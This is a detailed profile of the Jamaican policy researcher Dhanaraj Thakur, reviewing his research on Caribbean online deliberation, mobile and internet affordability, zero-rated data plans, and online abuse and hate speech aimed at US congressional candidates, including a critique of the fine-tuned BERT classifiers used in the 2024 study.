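# Dhanaraj Thakur: career and research, from internet access in the Caribbean to AI and civil rights

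## Education and university research in Jamaica and the United States

Dhanaraj Thakur is a public policy researcher from Jamaica. He studies who can use the internet, what drives some people out of public life online, and, more recently, how artificial intelligence affects both. He began his career in community development for the Jamaican government and earned a doctorate in the United States. In 2011 he joined the University of the West Indies at Mona, in Kingston, first as a junior research fellow and then as a lecturer in politics. He next became an assistant professor at Tennessee State University in Nashville. He then moved to the World Wide Web Foundation to work on affordable internet access, and later to the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group in Washington, where he was research director. Since January 2026 he has led an initiative on technology and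 civil rights at George Washington University Law School. Several online biographies still list the CDT job as his current one.

Thakur has first degrees in international relations from the University of the West Indies, Mona, and in computer studies from the University of Technology, Jamaica, and a master's in development studies from the London School of Economics, according to his profile at the Oxford Internet Institute, a department of the University of Oxford. The profile also says he worked on individual projects and planning for the Jamaican government, but gives no dates. Around 2005 he moved to Atlanta for a PhD in public policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech), and a Fulbright award from the US government supported the first two years. Tennessee State University also credits him with a Japan–Inter-American Development Bank scholarship and a 2008 appointment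 as Internet Society ambassador to the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting on how the internet should be run. He also spent time at the Oxford institute working on his dissertation. No date is published for the stay, but it must have been before the summer of 2010 because he was still a doctoral candidate.

### Three Caribbean email lists

Thakur (2010), in *Online Deliberation Among Regional Civil Society Groups*, started from the complaint that policy in some Caribbean countries serves a small elite. Deliberative democracy, a school of political theory, offered one possible remedy. In this theory, a decision gets its legitimacy from prior discussion in which everyone affected can give reasons, hear criticism and reconsider, rather than from a vote alone. Thakur wanted to know whether such discussion happens by email among people scattered across many small states.

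He looked for it in civil society groups, meaning organisations outside government and business, such as charities, campaigns and community associations. Each of the three he chose ran an email list:

- CIVIC, the Caribbean ICT Virtual Community, discussed policy on information and communication technologies (ICTs), such as phones, computers and the internet.
- GCFINet, the network of the Gulf and Caribbean Fisheries Institute, dealt with marine and environmental questions.
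- SCVP, Supporting Caribbean Vulnerable Populations, dealt with HIV/AIDS, drug abuse and related health problems.

Earlier researchers had mostly studied chat rooms and open discussion boards, and had found little deliberation there. Thakur thought deliberation was more likely on a list with a narrower purpose, identifiable members and a moderator, where people could reply in their own time. That choice of setting affects how his results can be interpreted.

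His main method was content analysis, in which researchers sort texts into defined categories, count them and check that different coders agree. He rebuilt the email threads from the lists' archives. For each list, he divided the threads into groups and sampled from each group, a method called stratified sampling. He coded both whole threads and individual sentences, and two colleagues, Elena Berger and Thomas Woodson, carried out the reliability tests. He also used statistical tests, close reading of particular exchanges and interviews with list members.

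Thakur split deliberation into three dimensions. The first, reasoned argument, was the easiest to count. A sentence such as "I like X because of Y" counted as a reasoned argument, with Y as the reason. A poor explanation counted as much as a good one, because he considered it the participants' job to weigh reasons. He coded stories and jokes separately, as another way of supporting a position.

He expected more reasons in threads with a wider mix of countries and occupations, because people who do not share a background have more explaining to do. For the mix of countries he used a Blau index, a standard measure of diversity:

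Blau index = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of participants from country i. The index is 0 if everyone comes from one country and 0.75 if four participants come from four different countries. He also compared threads in which the moderator took part with those in which the moderator did not, and checked whether it made a difference if a thread dealt with the list's main topic or with the region as a whole.

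Both kinds of diversity and the moderator's presence were associated with a higher proportion of reasoned arguments. The strength of these associations varied from list to list, as did the influence of topic and scope. Thakur turned the diversity findings into an article, "Diversity in the Online Deliberations of NGOs in the Caribbean", listed under 2012 publications in the University of the West Indies' *Department of Government* report for 2011–12. In the article, he suggested that such online forums could be useful in international policy-making.

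Reciprocity, the second dimension, is the extent to which participants answer one another. Thakur expected it to rise in longer threads, in threads with quicker replies and as a list grew older. He also expected it to rise as participants came closer to sending, and receiving, equal numbers of emails. For emails sent, he found the opposite, with less equal posting in more reciprocal threads. This could happen when, for example, two members trade ten messages while four others send one each. Thakur concedes that the result "does not augur well" for the theory, whose ideal calls for both reciprocity and equal participation. His introductory chapter nonetheless recommends more equal participation as good for reciprocity, which seems inconsistent with the finding unless he meant emails received.

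Reflection is harder to observe because it happens in people's heads. Thakur followed a proposal by two earlier researchers, Graham and Witschge, and looked at counterarguments, because how a writer responds to somebody else's reasons gives some sign of how far the writer has considered them. He then applied conversation analysis, a method for studying talk turn by turn, to the emails. He looked at details such as how writers pick out the person they are addressing ("speaker selection") and how they handle agreement and disagreement ("preference organization"). Some of these moves were associated with particular forms of reflection. In the interviews, members said that being able to refer back to past discussion and not having to answer emails instantly help people reflect.

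Thakur then compared the three dimensions and found no more than one significant correlation among them in any list. Reasoned argument and reciprocity were not significantly correlated in any list, so a thread could contain many reasons but few replies, or many replies but few reasons. He concluded that deliberation as a whole is difficult to observe in practice.

Thakur's statement that diversity had "a positive impact" on reasoned argument is stronger than his evidence supports. The correlations show that more diverse threads also contained a larger share of reasons, but not that diversity produced those reasons. A contentious regional question might attract people from many countries and also need more explaining, and a moderator might join arguments that are already under way. Nor does a missing correlation prove that two things are unrelated, since a modest sample can miss a weak link.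 Thakur also selected the three lists himself, so they cannot represent Caribbean civil society in general. However, reasons and reciprocity showed no significant link on any of the three lists, which covered fisheries, telecoms and health, so that result is harder to attribute to the quirks of one group.

He advised the groups on each of the dimensions. He recommended that moderators be more active and that members get chances to know one another. He also suggested that people reply inline, beneath the passage they are answering, and have easier access to old messages. Each list, he said, should decide whether making decisions is part of its purpose. Several members told him that policy-makers on the lists benefited from them, but he had chosen at the start not to examine whether the discussions changed any policy.

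### Who gains from a new technology

As a doctoral student, Thakur also wrote two papers on Jamaica alone, about who gets to take part and who benefits. *ICTs and Community Participation*, an undated paper from this period, proposes a framework for judging projects that use technology to involve community groups in government decisions. The framework covers the community's social and economic circumstances, the extent of participation, the purpose of the technology, and the balance between fitting into local political structures and leaving room for real influence. Its most usable part is a scale of participation with four levels. At the lowest level, people only receive information. At the second, officials consult them on an agenda the officials have set. At the third, people choose the issues and make recommendations, but the authorities keep the final decision. At the highest level, people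 make the decisions themselves.

He applied the framework to the Jamaica Social Policy Evaluation Project, a government programme with some British funding. In its youth scheme, community groups identified local problems and gathered data on them, with support from a team of academics, officials and managers. A cross-party group of three parliamentarians was to act on the results. As designed, the scheme looks like the third step of the scale. Thakur admitted that the framework is better at describing than explaining, because it does not cover how its parts affect one another. His evidence also came mainly from government reports and from the programme's own coordinator and staff, who had the most reason to think well of the scheme.

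*The Distributional Consequences of Mobile Phones in Jamaica* (Thakur and Cozzens, 2008) examines winners and losers more directly, by looking at what different groups got from mobile phones. Susan Cozzens, a Georgia Tech professor, was Thakur's dissertation adviser. The digital divide is the gap between those who can get and use the internet and those who cannot, either between countries or between groups within a country. Researchers who study it often start instead by counting connections. By that measure, mobile phones were a great success in Jamaica. Under a monopoly, mobile lines reached 4.6% of the population by 1999. The government opened the market from 2000, and by 2006 there were about 93 subscriptions for every 100 people.

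Poorer Jamaicans had gained a good deal from mobile phones. Many had never had a landline, and could now keep up with relatives, find work in the informal economy and arrange money transfers from abroad, which made up more than 15% of national income. But about 97% of low-income users were on pre-paid service, which cost 40–100% more per minute than a contract, and 36% of them thought pre-paid was the cheaper option. Many also bought two handsets because calls between networks were expensive. Yet pre-paid service was also the reason so many people had a phone at all. The effect on jobs was mixed too, as the old monopoly cut its workforce from 5,000 to around 1,700, while its main rival employed about 900.

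Thakur and Cozzens based this on interviews from the summer of 2007 with people in government, industry, universities and non-governmental organisations. Their information about poor users came from other researchers' surveys and fieldwork. One of those researchers, Dunn, later published fuller results that support their account. *From voice ubiquity to mobile broadband* (Dunn, 2009) drew on a survey of 1,174 low-income Jamaicans, 94% of whom had used a mobile in the previous three months. Thakur and Cozzens had worried that illiteracy would keep the poor from more advanced services, and Dunn's follow-up fieldwork found that many poor rural and inner-city young people made voice calls because they could not read or write well enough even to text.

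The same 2009 issue of the journal *info* included a case study by Thakur and Michael Best of how Liberia made telecommunications policy after its war. Best, who taught international affairs and computing at Georgia Tech, sat on Thakur's dissertation committee, and Thakur thanked Best and Cozzens for research work that took him to many countries. Thakur also continued to study the question about winners and losers. In 2012 he published articles applying it to mobile phones in Canada and to open-source software in North America, and in 2014 he and Cozzens published an edited book, *Innovation and Inequality*.

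### Mona and Nashville

Thakur's first university post after his doctorate was in gender studies. The University of the West Indies' *Institute for Gender and Development Studies* report for 2010–11 lists him as acting junior research fellow from 1 February to 31 July 2011, helping to coordinate research projects. In August he became Lecturer in Politics in the Department of Government, specialising in research methods, which he taught to undergraduates. He also ran a research design seminar for doctoral and MPhil students and designed a new course, Internet and Democracy, which the department launched in 2012–13.

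Neither university gives a date for his move to Tennessee. The University of the West Indies' *Department of Government* report for 2012–13 does not include him among that year's departures, so he probably stayed at Mona until at least mid-2013. Tennessee State's biography describes the 2014 book as his most recent publication, so he was in Nashville at some point after July 2014. At Tennessee State he was an assistant professor of public administration and taught graduate courses on research methods, e-government and the politics of US policy-making. He had left both faculty posts by April 2018, when he spoke at a workshop of the ITU (2018), the United Nations telecommunications agency.

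While he was there, he was also a research fellow of the Centre for Leadership and Governance at Mona, Jamaica, which the political scientist Lloyd Waller directed. Gender, a secondary topic in his dissertation, had by now become a separate subject of his research. In 2012 he had given a conference paper on gender and reciprocity in the Caribbean email lists. The University of the West Indies' *Department of Government* report for 2014–15 lists among its 2015 publications a chapter he wrote with Maziki Thame on the "patriarchal state" and gender policy in Jamaica.

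The same year, Thakur, Waller, Shinique Walters and Stephen Johnson wrote a 33-page report on violence against women and the use of technology in Jamaica. According to Waller's publication list at the University of the West Indies, the centre published it with FRIDA, a regional fund for digital innovation in Latin America and the Caribbean, and the four presented the findings at Mona that November. Thakur's earlier studies had mostly focused on people's need for more access to technology, on fairer terms. This report examined technology's role in harm to women, a subject he returned to years later at CDT in research on the abuse of political candidates.

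## Research on affordable internet access at the World Wide Web Foundation

After his work with Cozzens on the cost of mobile phones for poor Jamaicans, Thakur studied the cost of internet access in many more countries at the World Wide Web Foundation. The foundation was a non-profit that Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, and Rosemary Leith set up in 2009 to get more people online. In October 2013 it launched the Alliance for Affordable Internet (A4AI), which lobbied governments in low- and middle-income countries for policies that would lower prices.

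At A4AI's launch, the philanthropic investment firm Omidyar Network (2013) listed itself, Google and the British and US aid agencies as global sponsors. The 30 or so other members included Microsoft, the mobile operator Digicel, the Swedish government and several civil society groups. *Enabling Affordability, Driving Development* (Seltzer, 2013) also listed Facebook. By 2016 A4AI had more than 80 members. They could comment on its policy advice before publication, so companies that sold data and online services had a say in advice about their own products.

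Thakur was working for A4AI by November 2015, when it published a research brief he had prepared. An undated HuffPost author page lists him as research manager, and by April 2018 he was senior research manager, according to the ITU. That September the Web Foundation (2018) created the post of research director for him, in which he led and coordinated research across the foundation. By November 2020 he had moved to CDT.

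The foundation closed at the end of September 2024. In a public letter, its founders wrote that nearly 70% of the world was now online, up from just over 20% in 2009, and that many other organisations now defended users' rights (Web Foundation, 2024). Berners-Lee wanted to concentrate on Solid, a system meant to give people control of their own data. A4AI does not seem to have announced its own closure separately. Its executive director, Sonia Jorge, was by then working at the Global Digital Inclusion Partnership, a newer coalition with similar aims.

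### The price of a gigabyte

A4AI measured affordability by comparing the price of a fixed amount of mobile data with average income:

Affordability (%) = price of 1GB of mobile data ÷ average monthly income × 100

Average income here is gross national income per person, the total income of a country's residents divided by its population. A4AI launched with the UN Broadband Commission's target of prices below 5% of monthly income. A4AI's *Redefining affordability and setting a new target* (2016) proposed a stricter target, 1GB for no more than 2% of average monthly income, or "1 for 2". The commission adopted the 2% threshold in January 2018, as the Web Foundation reported in *UN Broadband Commission adopts new target for affordable internet* (2018).

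Some countries were far from meeting these targets. In 2013 Berners-Lee cited a study in which 1GB in Mozambique could cost well over two months' wages, or more than 200% of a month's wages. If wages stayed the same, the price would have to fall by more than 97.5% to meet the 5% target and by more than 99% to meet "1 for 2".

A4AI wanted the lower threshold because average income hides inequality. If the poorest fifth of a population receives 5% of national income, their average income is a quarter of the national average. Data priced at 2% of the national average then costs them 8% of their income. Under the old target, it could cost them 20%.

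In 2018, 24 of the 61 countries that A4AI assessed met its "1 for 2" affordability target, ITPulse reported. In *Advancing affordability to connect the next 50%*, a slide presentation from his time as research director, Thakur said that policy scores had risen by only 1% in a year, the smallest improvement since 2014. He recommended national broadband plans with deadlines and targets for women's access, along with more public access and cost-cutting strategies suited to each country's geography.

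It is harder to show that lower prices bring people online. In ITU (2025) data, countries where mobile broadband takes a larger share of income have fewer internet users and use less data per subscription. But because the measure includes income, poor countries can score badly even when their data is cheap, and they have fewer internet users for many other reasons too. The best reply to this objection is that people often name cost as a barrier, as women did in a 2015 Web Foundation survey of poor urban areas. Such answers are weaker evidence than an experiment, but they do not depend on comparing rich countries with poor ones.

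The measure also leaves out the price of a phone. GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025), from the mobile operators' trade body, defines affordability to cover both a phone and a data bundle. A4AI's deputy director, Eleanor Sarpong, wrote in 2021 that almost 2.5 billion people lived in countries where the cheapest smartphone cost more than a quarter of average monthly income. A4AI tracked phone prices separately, but a country could meet "1 for 2" even if many of its people could not afford a phone.

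A4AI later raised the target to 5GB for 2% of income by 2026 and explained the change in *Affordable Internet*. Africa was then far from meeting this target. Thakur's *Women's Experience of Taxation on OTT Services in East and Southern Africa* (2019) had put the average price of 1GB there at 7.1% of income. ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2024) gives 3–7% for the standard mobile packages it prices in Africa, against less than 0.5% in Europe. These packages differ from A4AI's single gigabyte, so the figures are not directly comparable, but all the African ones were still above 2%.

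### Free and subsidised data plans

Thakur's most detailed study at A4AI examined "zero-rated" services, which were sites or apps that some operators let customers use without paying for the data. Facebook's Free Basics, for example, gave free access to Facebook and a set of other sites. Supporters hoped these services would bring poor people online.

The project covered Colombia, Peru, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, India, Bangladesh and the Philippines. For *The Impacts of Emerging Mobile Data Services in Developing Countries* (2015), Thakur worked with Jorge and other colleagues to sort more than 180 data plans into four types. He also prepared A4AI's *Mobile Data Services* (2016), for which the team surveyed 1,000 mobile internet users in each country. People answered on their phones and received airtime as payment. The team set quotas for men and women and weighted the answers by each operator's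 market share.

| Way of getting online | What the user gets | Share of plans on offer | Share of users who mainly used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-cost plan | Data for any site at the advertised price | 33% | 50% |
| Service-specific plan | A paid bundle for particular sites or apps | 51% | 19% |
| Zero-rated plan | Particular sites or apps with no data charge | 13% | 4% |
| Earned data | Data in return for, say, watching an advert | 3% | 2% |
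| Public Wi-Fi | A hotspot outside the operator's service | – | 21% |

Only 10% of users had ever tried zero-rating. The proportion was above 20% in Bangladesh and the Philippines but below 1% in Nigeria. Among those who had tried it, 88% had been online before. Zero-rating had therefore introduced only about 1% of the people surveyed, or roughly 100 out of 8,000, to the internet. Most people who had used it (63%) now had a paid plan, and more than half of those still used the free service. Thakur thought zero-rating mostly helped people stay online, by making their paid data last longer.

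The team also asked everyone which limit they would accept in return for free data. Almost half preferred a time limit and a third preferred a data cap. Only 18% chose unlimited use of a few sites, which is how most zero-rating worked.

Surveying internet users is a poor way to find out what would help people who are offline. In all eight countries, mobile internet users were a minority, and Thakur acknowledged that a survey of poor or rural people might find more zero-rating. Many of the free services were also new, so most existing users had first gone online before they could have used one. A better test would follow offline people before and after an operator launches a free service. The survey better supports the narrower finding that existing users wanted access to the whole internet.

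The final report, A4AI's *Policy Guidelines for Affordable Mobile Data Services* (2016), names no individual author. It drew on the survey, 20 interviews and a consultation with members. A4AI advised governments not to assume that zero-rating would achieve universal access and, in most cases, not to ban it. It recommended that regulators step in only if there was evidence of harm. It also recommended that free plans give access to as much of the web as possible and that no operator have exclusive rights to them. The same applied to public services, such as the Jamaican government's plan to let people use its websites without data charges.

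Critics said that free access to a few popular services would shut out their competitors. A4AI replied that the limited research available had found no such harm, that most operators offering zero-rating were smaller ones, and that their deals were not exclusive. Part of this reply came from an operator that had gained customers through Free Basics and so was not neutral. India's telecoms regulator had already taken the opposite view, and Princeton CITP, in *How Does Zero-Rating Affect Mobile Data Usage?*, described its decision as an effective ban.

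The introduction to Belli, Pahwa and Manzar's *The Value of Internet Openness in Times of Crisis* (2020) raises a harder problem for A4AI's wait-and-see approach. Companies sponsor free access partly to collect personal data and build habits, and poorer users with small data allowances have a strong reason to stay in the free apps. In Brazil more than half of users had such plans, and 95% of those said they mostly went online for messaging and social media. By the time a regulator can prove harm, the habits and the data collection may be well established. A4AI argued that data protection law should cover these services, and that governments should keep reviewing the evidence and change course if necessary. This is a weak answer in countries without effective data protection. Two of the book's editors, Luca Belli and Osama Manzar, were on A4AI's advisory body.

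### Meaningful connectivity

The same book includes a chapter by Thakur, Jorge and Teddy Woodhouse, a colleague who later became A4AI's senior research manager. They argue that official statistics set too low a standard for being online by counting anyone who has used the internet in the past three months. Somebody who opens one app a month counts the same as somebody who works remotely and streams films every day. During the COVID-19 pandemic, this difference in access determined who could attend online classes.

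A4AI had developed an alternative, "meaningful connectivity", from household surveys, focus groups and interviews in Colombia, Indonesia and Ghana. A person has it if they meet four minimum standards:

- a 4G mobile connection, which is fast enough for video;
- a smartphone;
- a fixed connection at home, work or a place of study, so that they do not have to ration data;
- daily internet use.

Thakur and his co-authors added access to the open internet as a further requirement for being meaningfully connected. Surveys could ask whether, in the past three months, a person had relied only on a zero-rated plan or had experienced a shutdown or a blocked app. Anyone who had would not count as meaningfully connected. This fits A4AI's earlier advice on zero-rating, since a government could still allow the plans but could not count people who had nothing else.

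The shutdown rule would make the figures hard to interpret. After a one-day national shutdown, nobody affected would count as meaningfully connected for three months, even though their phones and networks had not changed. Reporting shutdowns separately would be clearer.

A more basic objection is that half the world was still offline in 2020, and a higher standard could draw money away from them and towards people who already have some access. The authors reply that general access policies make inequality worse if they treat a basic connection and a good one as the same. They also say that countries should set their own gradual targets, such as increasing 4G use over five years in both towns and rural areas. This makes the standard more realistic, but a government with a limited budget still has to choose between a first connection for one village and a better connection for another.

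The four standards also do little to measure whether people benefit from being online, which was the original idea. Someone may have 4G, a smartphone and home broadband but lack the skills to use them well. Belli and his co-authors point out that a smartphone may let people use apps but not create them. Thakur's version has the advantage of being measurable with a few simple survey questions.

### Women's access

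Thakur, Jorge and Woodhouse wanted any count of meaningful connectivity to include separate figures for women and men. In his slides, Thakur cited the foundation's 2015 survey of poor urban areas in ten cities, where 37% of women were online compared with 59% of men. He also described women as 50% less likely than men to use the internet. The survey percentages make women only 37% less likely than men to be online, so the 50% figure must come from another calculation.

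One proposed remedy was for governments to use money they already had in universal service and access funds. These public funds, usually financed by a levy on telecoms companies, are for connecting people the market would not reach. The Web Foundation's *Universal Service & Access Funds* (2018), a report from Thakur's time at A4AI, estimated that US$408 million lay unused in such funds in Africa. Jorge called on governments to spend this money, with at least half going to projects that would bring more women online, according to UN Women's *Over US$400 million sitting dormant in public funds*. In his slides, Thakur also recommended using the funds.

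If the money is already sitting unspent, a shortage of money is not holding these projects back, and a quota for women could slow spending further if officials have too few suitable projects. To address this, Jorge demanded prompt and effective spending as well as the quota. Some suitable projects can be simple. Thakur suggested offering public Wi-Fi in libraries and community centres because, in his data plans survey, 34% of women used public Wi-Fi compared with 27% of men, after adjusting for age, education, country and other factors. Three years later, in A4AI's *2021 Affordability Report*, Jorge was still arguing that the funds could do much more.

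In his 2019 presentation, Thakur examined how taxes on social media affected women's access in three African countries. Uganda charged people 200 shillings, about 5 US cents, for each day they used services such as Facebook and WhatsApp. That comes to about $1.62 for a month of daily use. Anyone earning less than $81 a month would spend more than 2% of their income on the tax before buying any data. Because women earn less than men on average, the flat charge takes a larger share of their income.

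A4AI (2022) later reported that the gender gap in internet use in South Asia narrowed from 137% in 2018 to 107% in 2020. A gap can exceed 100% only if the difference between men's and women's rates is divided by the women's rate, so men there went from being about 2.4 times as likely as women to be online to about 2.1 times. By the same formula, the gap in the ten-city survey was 59%.

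## Research director at the Center for Democracy & Technology

At the World Wide Web Foundation, Thakur had studied why fewer women than men were online. At the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a non-partisan non-profit founded in 1994, he studied women's experiences online, particularly those of candidates for the US Congress. The John S. and James L. Knight Foundation gave CDT grants for both of its candidate studies.

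Thakur was writing for CDT by 2 October 2020, when it published his and a colleague's account of a workshop on disinformation, race and gender. As research director, he led studies on human rights and civil liberties online, according to his contributor page at Tech Policy Press. He held the post until he left for George Washington University. At CDT he wrote about election disinformation in the United States, Brazil and France with William Adler, and about data-sharing with Gabriel Nicholas. His closest collaborator on the candidate research was DeVan Hankerson, CDT's research manager.

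He also sat on the advisory board of #ShePersisted, which works against online attacks on women in politics. The candidate research cites the group's publications. His Bluesky profile lists him as a board member of #ShePersisted and of the Baltimore Digital Equity Coalition, which works on the city's digital divide.

### Tweets about candidates in 2020

*An Unrepresentative Democracy* (2022), a report edited by Thakur and Hankerson, examines whether women of colour who run for Congress face more abuse and false claims than other candidates, and how this affects them. Thakur was first author of its analysis of tweets, written with Hankerson, Michal Luria of CDT and Saiph Savage of Northeastern University. Maria Rodriguez of the University at Buffalo was first author of its interview study, written with Thakur, Hankerson and Miriam Valdovinos of the University of Denver.

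The tweet study was a content analysis, like Thakur's dissertation, but much larger. The team found Twitter accounts for 958 of the 1,149 people who ran for the House or Senate in November 2020, and drew a random sample of 292, stratified by party, gender, race and chamber. For each candidate, it collected up to 400 random tweets from October and November that mentioned, replied to or quoted the candidate. This produced 103,952 tweets, and the team calculated its published rates from the 49,052 that were directed at or about the candidates.

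Ten coders checked the tweets for 15 types of abuse, including sexism, racism, incitement to violence and doxing (publishing someone's private details). They also marked false claims, whatever the writer's intent. A claim did not have to be about the candidate, so a tweet calling postal votes fraudulent counted too. When a coder could not tell whether a claim was true, two lead researchers consulted fact-checking sites and lists of unreliable sources. If they could not tell either, they did not count the claim as false.

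In a test week, pairs of coders labelled the same 5,000 tweets. The team measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The coders scored 0.52 for both abuse and false claims, which is usually called moderate. In the study, 12.6% of tweets were labeled abusive. If two coders each label that share, a kappa of 0.52 means that the second would label as abusive only about 58% of the tweets the first did. For false claims, which were rarer, the figure is about 53%. After the test week, only one coder read each tweet. Random disagreement mostly makes differences between groups harder to see. Disagreement could explain a gap only if coders judged similar tweets differently depending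 on the candidate.

| | Women of colour | Men of colour | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates in sample | 38 | 42 | 65 | 147 |
| Tweets with a false claim | 6.0% | 3.9% | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| Abusive tweets | 12.2% | 10.9% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Tweets with both | 3.3% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Sexist share of abusive tweets | 29.7% | 3.1% | 21.5% | 1.4% |
| Racist share of abusive tweets | 22.9% | 20.8% | 3.1% | 1.0% |
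| Share of abusive tweets promoting violence | 4.7% | 1.9% | 0.6% | 1.0% |

White men received the highest rate of abuse among the four groups, but racist abuse was more common against women of colour, making up about 2.8% of all tweets about them, against 0.15% for white men. Tweets about women of colour were also more likely to be mainly about the candidate's identity (6.2%, against 2.2% for white women and 0.4% for white men). From reading the tweets, the team had the impression that people often abused white men for something they had said and women of colour unprompted, but it did not measure this.

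The finding on false claims is stronger. Women of colour received false claims at about twice the rate of white candidates and one and a half times the rate of men of colour. Black women had the highest rate, at 7.5%. Party explains some of this, because Democrats received more false claims than Republicans and 31 of the 38 women of colour were Democrats. But among Democrats alone, women of colour still had the highest rate, at 6.4%. Among Republicans, white women received slightly more than women of colour, but this means little because the sample included only seven Republican women of colour.

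I would not put much weight on the finding about violence.

About 38 tweets promoted violence against women of colour, and a few candidates could account for most of them. Thakur and his co-authors say their results held in regressions that allowed for each candidate's number of followers, but the report's results appendix includes only chi-squared tests. These treat every tweet as independent, although up to 400 concern the same person, so the differences are less certain than the tests suggest. The team collected the tweets in May and June 2022, after Twitter and its users had 18 months to delete the worst. Thakur and his co-authors suspect that a complete set would show worse abuse of women of colour, which is plausible, but their data cannot confirm it.

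### Does abuse hinder candidates?

In the report's subtitle, Thakur and colleagues state that disinformation and abuse "hinder" women of colour who run for office. They acknowledge that counting tweets cannot show this, so they also interviewed seven campaign staff and 13 women of colour who had run for Congress in 2020. Ten of the candidates were Democrats, two were Republicans and one was an independent.

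Interviewees said some candidates cried over the abuse they read, and some handed their accounts to staff to avoid seeing more. One staff member described colleagues working 60 or 70 hours a week and then facing the abuse on Facebook at night. At least four candidates wrote most of their own posts, often because they could not afford help. Online adverts helped campaigns reach voters but also attracted more abuse. One campaign followed party advice not to respond to hostile comments, and a staff member thought this had sometimes let false rumours stand. Most candidates had reported posts to the platforms, but only one interviewee had got anything removed.

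The candidates believed their attackers wanted them to leave politics. Most finished their campaigns anyway, and many are still in politics. The team interviewed only women who had run, so these findings do not show whether abuse kept other women from running. The team also did not interview white candidates or men of colour, so it could not compare how abuse affected the different groups.

Other sources provide some evidence that abuse deters people from seeking or staying in office. Kiah Morris, a state representative in Vermont, reported at least 26 threatening incidents to the police between 2016 and 2018, and resigned three months before the end of her second term. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Abusing Women in Politics* (2024) cites Brennan Center research in which 43% of state legislators reported threats or abuse and 40% said abuse had made them unwilling to seek re-election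 or higher office. But survey respondents do not always act as they say they will, and these figures do not isolate women of colour or online abuse.

The evidence supports the more modest claim that abuse makes campaigning more painful and takes up time and money. It does not show that abuse reduces the vote for women of colour, or how far it explains why they were about 10% of congressional candidates in 2020 but 20% of the population. A better test would compare candidates with similar election results and check whether those who received more abuse were less likely to run again.

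Thakur and Finkel (2024) made a stronger claim in *2024 US Election*, an article for Tech Policy Press. They wrote that the attacks are intended to stop women from taking part in politics. His co-author, Müge Finkel, directs the Ford Institute for Human Security at the University of Pittsburgh. Some attackers surely have that aim, but the 2022 study did not examine who the attackers were or what they wanted, and counting hostile posts cannot show their motives.

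### Language models and the 2024 election

For the next presidential election, Thakur and Finkel used AI to label the posts. They published the results in a CDT brief, *Hated More* (Thakur and Finkel, 2024), with contributions from colleagues at Pittsburgh and at Koç University in Istanbul. A conference paper from the same project, *Intersectional hatred* (Finkel, Thakur and colleagues, 2025), reports the same main findings. Its other authors include Steven Finkel, Amanda Zaner and Jungmin Han.

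The brief defines offensive speech as words that demean, threaten, insult or ridicule a candidate. Hate speech is offensive speech that also refers to the candidate's identity, such as race, gender, religion or sexual orientation. The method had five steps:

1. The team listed all 1,031 congressional candidates with accounts on X, as Twitter was now called, and recorded their race, gender and party.
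2. It searched X for posts that mentioned them between 20 May and 23 August 2024. It dropped posts that were not in English or mentioned more than three accounts, which left 809,296.
3. People labelled a set of posts to serve as training examples.
4. The team used these to fine-tune existing language models, which means training them further until they reproduce the human labels as well as possible. One model identified offensive posts and another identified hate speech. Others sorted the posts into types, such as threats and ridicule.
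5. The models labelled the whole collection, and the team compared the rates for different groups of candidates.

The models were versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which date from 2018 and 2019. The conference paper's title calls them large language models, but they are far smaller than the models behind today's chatbots and are mainly useful for classifying text.

On average, 16% of posts were offensive. The rate was 23% for Asian-American women, 21% for Black women and 18% for white women, while Latina women and both groups of men were close to the average. Hate speech made up less than 1% of posts overall but 4% of those about Black women, more than three times the rate for white women and more than 18 times the rate for white men.

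Hate speech made up 2.5% of posts about Democratic women of colour but only 0.1% of posts about Republican women of colour. Among all women, however, Republicans had the higher rate (2.2% against 1.4%), so white Republican women must have received a good deal of hate speech. The brief does not give the number of posts about Republican women of colour. If there were few, a few more hateful posts would greatly change the ratio between the parties.

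Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for president, had lower rates of offensive posts (11%) and hateful posts (0.3%) than the women of colour running for Congress. Thakur and Finkel suggest that enthusiasm about her entry into the race, or her choice not to campaign on her identity, may partly explain this. She also entered the race only in late July, about two-thirds of the way through the period.

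The two studies differ too much to show a trend. In 2020 Asian-American women had the lowest rate of abuse, at 5.6%, and in 2024 they had the highest rate of offensive speech. But the 2020 sample included only four of them, and the definitions changed between the studies. The first study used no more than 400 tweets per candidate, while the second used every post its researchers could find. If the 2024 rates pool all posts, as the wording suggests, a candidate with 50,000 mentions counts a hundred times as much as one with 500. A few well-known women could then determine the figure for a small group.

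According to the brief, the team trained its own models because existing ones did not fit its definitions or performed too poorly. The brief does not give error rates for the new models. Error rates matter most when the thing being counted is rare. If 50 of 10,000 posts are hate speech, and a model finds 40 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless posts, then about 100 of the roughly 140 posts it flags, or more than two-thirds, will be harmless.

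The models labelled only about 0.2% of posts about white men as hate speech, so false alarms cannot have exceeded about 0.2% of those posts. If the false alarm rate was the same for every group, false alarms could not explain the 4% rate for Black women.

The error rate may differ between groups, though. Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze found in *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes* that people who label training data disproportionately mark tweets in African American English as hateful or offensive, and that BERT-based models pick up this bias. If Black candidates attract more posts in that dialect, they could also attract more false alarms. Researchers can find out by having people check random samples of flagged and unflagged posts for each group of candidates, and reporting each group's errors separately.

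### The limits of AI in moderation

In 2022 Thakur and colleagues decided against automated coding. They argued that software might detect an insult but fail to identify whether it was aimed at the candidate or an opponent, and might misclassify a slur that a community has reclaimed as an attack. They thought false claims were even harder to code, because someone has to separate fact from opinion and then check the factual claims. The 2024 study used automation to detect abuse but did not count false claims.

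The two studies also show why automation is attractive. Each coder in the first study labelled about 10,000 tweets, so labelling the 2024 collection by hand would have required about 80 coders. Because the work was unpleasant, the team limited it to four hours a day and met weekly to discuss its effects. Many coders stayed off social media in their own time. Large platforms have far more posts to review and much less time to decide on them.

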